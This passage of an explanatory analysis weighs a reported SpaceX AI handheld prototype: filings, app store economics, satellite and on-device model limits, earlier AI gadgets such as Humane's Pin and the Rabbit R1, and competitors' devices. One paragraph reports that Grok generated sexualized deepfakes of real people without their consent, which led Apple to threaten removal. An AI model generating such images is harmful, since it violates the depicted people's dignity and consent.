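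SpaceX and Musk appear to have made no later statement about the prototype by early December, and there appear to be no reports of a second showing. Now that SpaceX is a public company, Regulation FD generally bars it from giving material information to selected investors without also telling the public. To repeat the reported demonstration, SpaceX would therefore have to decide that the device was immaterial, get everyone in the room to agree to confidentiality, or make a public announcement.

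### Trademarks, radio approvals and job advertisements

SpaceX applied to register the name "Starlink Mobile" on October 16, 2025. The application covered "telecommunications services" and the two-way transmission of text, voice and audio, according to FutureParty's *SpaceX Files Mobile-Service Trademark*. That description fits the satellite business SpaceX already had. Trademark offices put phones and phone service in separate classes.

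SpaceX policy official Udrivolf Pica also talked about service for ordinary smartphones, with a target of 150 megabits per second per user, according to *SpaceX Official Reveals New Details About Next-Gen Cell Service* (2026).

A trademark application for the device could stay hidden for a while. A company can file first in a country whose register is hard to search, then file in the United States within six months and claim the earlier filing date. SpaceX may also not have a name to register yet.

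Approval from the Federal Communications Commission would be much better evidence of a product. A phone-like device generally needs the agency's certification before a company can sell it in the United States. A laboratory tests its radio, an approved body issues the certificate, and the result goes into a public database. The applicant can ask to keep photographs and manuals confidential for up to 180 days. Under the agency's rules, demonstrating a prototype does not by itself require a certificate, so an investor could have held one long before any record existed. The May approval of the EchoStar transfer concerned the right to use frequencies and does not show whether SpaceX had built a device.

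Job advertisements are harder to interpret. SpaceX already employs people who design antennas, radios and home terminals, so an opening for a wireless engineer would not show that it is developing a handheld device. An opening for someone to work on a phone operating system or handset camera would be stronger evidence.

Neither side in the dispute appears to have cited an FCC certificate, a product trademark or a job advertisement for a SpaceX handheld. A thorough search of the databases that found nothing would be stronger evidence that none exists, because reporters can take months to notice a filing.

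### What should exist at each stage

The missing documents matter less if the reported project was still at an early stage, because most of the records that outsiders can check appear only toward the end of development.

| Stage | What to expect | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Internal slides, sketches, perhaps a patent application | Usually not, since patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months |
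| Prototype | Supplier agreements, photographs, confidentiality agreements | Only through a leak |
| Full development | Specialist hiring, larger orders for parts, perhaps a license for radio tests | Partly |
| Preparation for sale | FCC certification, a trademark covering devices, agreements with manufacturers and carriers | Mostly |
| Sale | A price, a launch announcement, a warranty and, if sales are large enough, a mention in the accounts | Yes |

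The Journal's sources described an early-stage prototype. The public is most likely to hear about a project at that stage through a leak, which is what the Journal reported. The filings and calls are therefore good evidence that SpaceX was not about to sell a device in 2026, but they barely affect the chance that it had shown someone a prototype.

These records will become more useful if time passes and no sign of the device appears in them. If the device was meant to use the new Starlink frequencies, SpaceX would have little reason to sell it before service begins in late 2027, and the certification would probably come that year. A device that relied on Wi-Fi or ordinary mobile networks could arrive sooner. But if SpaceX quietly dropped the project in the summer of 2026, the public record would look the same as if the project had never existed.

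## Why a company would build an AI device, and how such devices have fared

SpaceX's filings can't settle whether it had a prototype, so commentators have also asked whether a handheld device would make sense for the company. The Next Web and SiliconANGLE both discussed the Journal's report alongside Musk's reasons for wanting a device and the poor record of earlier AI gadgets. This circumstantial evidence can make a prototype more or less surprising, but it can't show that one existed, since a company may never build a device it has good reasons to build.

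### What the app stores charge

SpaceX sells Grok subscriptions on the web and through apps for iPhones and Android phones. When a customer subscribes inside an app, the app store's owner usually takes a commission. According to Apple's developer guide *Offer auto-renewable subscriptions*, the developer gets 70% of the price during a subscriber's first year and 85% after that. Since June 30, 2026, Google has charged 10% on subscriptions in the United States, the UK and the European Economic Area, plus 5% if it also handles the payment, according to its *Service fees*.

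Grok's main paid plan costs $30 a month. In March, that price covered SuperGrok, a plan for Grok alone, according to Business Today's *xAI makes Grok affordable with new SuperGrok Lite plan* (2026). Since October 12, it has covered Premium, a bundle that adds Cursor's coding tools and a paid X account, according to *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) from SpaceXSI, as the AI division is now called. The announcement lists no separate price for in-app purchases, so the table uses an assumed price of $30 everywhere, excluding taxes.

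| How the customer subscribes | Commission | Store takes per month | SpaceX keeps per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app, first year | 30% | $9.00 | $252 |
| iPhone app, later years | 15% | $4.50 | $306 |
| Android app, paying through Google | 15% | $4.50 | $306 |
| Android app, paying another way | 10% | $3.00 | $324 |
| Website, or a web link in a US iPhone app | 0% | $0 | $360, less card fees |

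A customer who subscribes in the iPhone app and stays for three years therefore costs SpaceX $216 in commissions, half of it in the first year. SpaceX would keep that money if the customer subscribed on its own device. It could sell the device at a $216 loss and break even, but only on customers who would otherwise have paid through the iPhone app for three years.

Many customers never pay through an app. X says on its help pages that its subscriptions are priced differently on phones because of app store fees, and it advises people to subscribe on the web for the lowest price, though this advice predates the October plans. SpaceX would have to charge about $43 to keep $30 after a 30% commission, so when it charges more in the app, the customer pays much of Apple's fee.

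In the United States, even people who start in the iPhone app can now avoid the fee. In 2021 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, won a court order requiring Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple complied in January 2024 but charged up to 27% on purchases made through the links. In April 2025 a federal judge found Apple in contempt of the order and barred it from charging any commission on those purchases. Sensor Tower, which tracks app sales, attributed much of the slowdown in Apple's US App Store to the ruling, according to MacRumors' *Apple's US App Store Commission Revenue Down 18% This Year* (2026).

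The free period may not last. An appeals court ruled in December 2025 that Apple could charge something, and Apple has asked for 15% on standard apps and 10% on subscription renewals, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking Outside* (2026). On a $30 monthly plan, that would be $4.50 or $3 a month. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal against the contempt finding on January 11, 2027, and a win could let Apple return to something like the old 27%, or $8.10 on the same plan, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

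In the first half of 2026, when investors supposedly saw the prototype, Americans could subscribe through a link in Grok's iPhone app, and SpaceX paid only card fees. Avoiding app-store fees was therefore a weaker reason to build a device than in 2022, when Musk first talked about making a phone.

Apple's commission was also small for a company of SpaceX's size. For example, if a million new subscribers paid through the iPhone app, the commission would cost SpaceX $108 million in their first year, less than 1% of what its AI division spent on equipment and other capital investment in 2025. A new phone system could easily cost more to develop.

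### Control over the phone

Apple's rules probably matter more to Musk than its fees, since he had cited censorship and Apple's and Google's abuse of their position as reasons to make a phone. Apple soon gave him an example when it privately threatened in January 2026 to remove Grok from the App Store for generating sexualized deepfakes of real people without their consent, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix and accepted the second. The threat became public when NBC News later obtained a letter Apple had sent to three US senators.

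At the end of the same month, Musk wrote that a phone was "not out of the question at some point". He was replying to people who were enthusiastic about a Starlink phone and didn't mention Apple, though the timing is suggestive. A SpaceX device would also have been a poor defense, because it would have kept Grok available only to the device's owners while iPhone users lost the app, and laws against such images would still have applied.

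Musk's companies xAI and X Corp. had already sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the two were working together to hold back competition in AI, according to PBS's *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI alleging they are stifling AI competition*. Two weeks before the suit, Musk had accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT over its rivals in the App Store rankings.

Apple had also built ChatGPT into Siri, the iPhone's assistant, and no developer can get its AI into Siri without Apple's agreement. An ordinary iPhone app can't read the screen in other apps or operate them. An assistant meant to answer messages and book trips needs that access, and a company that controls the operating system can grant it to its own AI. That access is a better reason than commissions for SpaceX to want its own device.

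A phone maker can put its own assistant at the center of a phone by modifying Android's basic code, which is free. That would be much cheaper than writing a new operating system.

### What SpaceX has, and what would be hard

SpaceX has more relevant assets than most companies new to AI devices. It owns Grok, runs satellites for mobile service, has agreed to buy spectrum and makes the terminals that Starlink's subscribers use. The Next Web also cites "manufacturing expertise through Tesla", but Tesla is a separate company with its own shareholders, and SpaceX would have to pay for its help.

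SpaceX's experience building Starlink terminals is less relevant to a handheld device than it seems, because the terminals don't have to run all day on a small battery. Starlink's smallest dish, the Mini, typically draws 25 to 40 watts. A phone battery holds roughly 15 watt-hours, so it would run the dish for about half an hour.

Connecting a phone to a satellite is difficult because the phone uses so little power. SpaceX's first mobile satellites fly about 360 kilometers up, while a cell tower might be 3.6 kilometers away. Radio signals spread out as they travel, and their strength falls with the square of the distance, so a signal is 10,000 times weaker at 100 times the distance. SpaceX makes up much of the difference with large antennas on the satellites, but roofs and walls can still block the signal. A slim device like the one the Journal's sources described would make a good satellite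 link harder because it has less room for its own antennas and battery.

For now, a satellite link is better suited to texts and some voice calls outdoors than to an assistant that needs a constant camera feed. A SpaceX device would need Wi-Fi or an ordinary mobile network most of the time, at least until the company's planned ground network exists.

Musk's "edge node" idea assumes that the AI will run on the device, which would reduce the need for a connection. Memory is the main limit. At half a byte per parameter (a number set during training), a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a good phone. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, while high-end phones typically have 12 or 16 gigabytes of working memory. The strongest models would have to stay in data centers, so a handheld could answer simple requests itself but would send harder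 ones over the network.

Apps are another obstacle. Amazon, which had far more experience selling gadgets to consumers, released the Fire Phone in 2014 with its own version of Android and without Google's app store. It took a $170 million charge that autumn, mostly because of unsold phones, and dropped the product the next year. AI might make apps less necessary by operating websites directly, but banks, messaging services and taxi companies can block software that does this.

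Hardware profits would not make up for many mistakes. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi promised in 2018 to cap its net profit on hardware at 5%, or $25 on a $500 device. The first year of iPhone commissions on a $30-a-month subscription is worth more than four times as much. A SpaceX device would make more sense as a way to sell subscriptions than as a product in its own right. Humane tried to make money from both its device and a subscription.

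### Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees, began shipping its AI Pin in April 2024. The Pin clipped to a shirt, answered spoken questions, took pictures and projected text onto the wearer's palm with a laser. It cost $700 plus $24 a month. In February 2025 Humane agreed to sell most of its assets to HP for $116 million. It shut down the Pin's servers at the end of that month, after which the Pins could no longer answer questions or make calls.

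The Next Web puts total sales of Humane's Pin at under 10,000, a figure that goes back to two reports from 2024. In June the New York Times reported that Humane had received about 10,000 orders, against the 100,000 Pins it hoped to sell that year. In August The Verge, citing internal sales data, reported that Humane had shipped about 10,000 and that returns had exceeded new purchases since May. By August, customers had kept only about 7,000. The Next Web's figure is therefore a fair summary of sales, but it probably overstates how many people wanted a Pin.

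The R1, from the startup Rabbit, was a bright orange handheld with a small screen and a scroll wheel. It cost $199, with no subscription. Rabbit advertised a "Large Action Model" that could use apps for the owner. According to The Next Web, the R1 attracted 100,000 pre-orders but had only about 5,000 active users after five months.

The R1 figures come from an interview that Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, gave to Fast Company in September 2024. Press reports at the time described the 5,000 as people who used the R1 on a given day. That makes "active users" somewhat misleading, because the count leaves out regular users who didn't use the device that day. Still, daily use by only 5% of customers would be alarmingly low for a phone. Rabbit did better than Humane, since it kept the R1 running and released redesigned software a year later.

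According to The Next Web, both products failed because people had to carry a second gadget that did less than the phone they already had. That is broadly right, though the products had other faults. Reviewers found the Pin slow and prone to overheating, and its projected text was hard to read in sunlight. At launch, the R1 worked with only a handful of services, and did so unreliably. Better engineering might have fixed these problems, but owners would still have had a phone as well.

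The R1 also shows how hard it is to judge a gadget's software by looking at it. About a week after the first R1s reached buyers, the website Android Authority got the device's main software running on an ordinary Android phone. Lyu objected that the R1 depended on custom software and Rabbit's servers, but the device did run on Android. Buyers had owned it for days without noticing. An investor who spent a few minutes with a SpaceX prototype would have had little chance of telling whether its operating system was proprietary.

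The "handset-like" device the Journal described would spare people from carrying a second gadget only if it could replace their phone. To do that, it would need calls, maps, payments, a good camera and a way to use the services people now reach through apps. If it did only what the Grok app does, its owner would still need a phone.

### The field in December 2026

News stories often list AI devices together when some are in shops and others are only rumors. The table separates them.

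| Device | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta's smart glasses | On sale since 2023 |
| ByteDance's Doubao phone | Went on sale in China in December 2025, in a small batch |
| Microsoft's AI badge for workers | Microsoft showed a prototype in June |
| OpenAI's speaker | OpenAI has announced its hardware work with Jony Ive, but the details come from press reports |
| OpenAI's phone | Only reported |
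| Apple's pin or pendant, and its smart glasses | Only reported |
| SpaceX's handheld | Only reported, and Musk denies it |

Meta's glasses are the clearest success. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that makes them with Meta, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025. The glasses take pictures, play sound and answer questions, but they rely on a phone for setup and much of their connection. People who already wear glasses or sunglasses don't have to carry anything extra. This supports The Next Web's explanation of why the Pin and the R1 failed, and it isn't very encouraging for a new handheld.

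The Doubao phone is closer to what the Journal described. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, put its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone priced at 3,499 yuan, about $500. The assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps. Within days some users had trouble logging in to WeChat, and ByteDance restricted what the assistant could do in financial apps and games. Although ByteDance had deep access to the phone's software, it still needed the cooperation of the companies whose apps people wanted to use. SpaceX would need the same cooperation for every service it doesn't own.

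OpenAI has gone further toward building a device than SpaceX is known to have. In 2025 it announced it was buying io, the hardware startup of Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). OpenAI later hired Paul Meade, who had run hardware engineering for Apple's Vision Pro headset.

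Details of OpenAI's device have come from leaks. In February The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a smart speaker with a camera for early 2027, as well as a lamp, and was considering glasses, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). In July Bloomberg described a screenless speaker with a battery and parts that move on their own, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026). Bloomberg added in August that the speaker was shaped like a doughnut and would cost over $300, slightly more than the $299 that Apple charges for HomeView, a smart home hub it launched in November. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* also gives 2027 as the possible launch year and mentions a legal dispute between OpenAI and Apple.

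OpenAI's phone is much less certain. The Next Web reported in July that OpenAI was developing it with Qualcomm and MediaTek for mass production in 2028, but Saleem had reported that OpenAI seemed to have picked MediaTek over Qualcomm. The Next Web also applies Altman's description "more peaceful" than an iPhone to the phone, but he made that comparison in November 2025 about the device he was developing with Ive, so the article probably confuses the two projects.

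Apple has not confirmed either of the AI wearables that reporters have attributed to it. In July, SiliconANGLE mentioned a pin or pendant and glasses with cameras, and MacRumors still called the glasses "rumored" in a November headline.

### Plausible stories and true ones

With so many competitors working on AI hardware, it would be unsurprising if SpaceX had built a prototype too. A prototype costs little, and a company that owns an AI lab and a satellite network would naturally consider combining them in a handheld device. The failures of Humane and Rabbit are a reason to doubt that SpaceX would sell many handhelds, or any, but hardly a reason to doubt that it built a prototype. The Journal's sources also said SpaceX might never make the product.

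But the same boom makes a false story easier to believe. Investors see more supplier samples and concept models, and may be unsure whose they are. A reporter or source who hears part of a story about a SpaceX gadget is also less likely to find it odd and check again.

These two effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a quiet year there is a 10% chance that SpaceX has a prototype. If it does, there is a 20% chance that a newspaper hears of it, and if it doesn't, there is a 1% chance of a mistaken report. The chance of a true report is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and the chance of a mistaken one is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%, so a report that appears is about 69% likely to be true.

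Suppose a boom in AI devices doubles the chance that SpaceX has a prototype, to 20%, and also doubles the chance of a mistaken report if it has none, to 2%. The overall chance of a true report rises to 4%, and that of a mistaken one to 1.6%. A report that appears is then about 71% likely to be true, hardly more than before, even though a prototype is twice as likely.

The boom would be stronger evidence for the Journal's report if it made true reports more common without also making mistaken ones more common. Nobody has measured how often either kind appears.

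The reports about OpenAI's speaker have stronger support than the SpaceX report, which relies on one newspaper's unnamed sources. The Information and Bloomberg both described a speaker with a camera, in reports five months apart, and OpenAI had publicly spent billions of dollars on a hardware company. The two outlets may have shared a source, and the speaker could still change or never go on sale.

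The apparent lack of a satellite link counts slightly in favor of the Journal's account, because rumors about a Musk phone usually involve Starlink, and someone guessing at what SpaceX might build would probably have included it. But the device may have a satellite link that the Journal's sources didn't mention.
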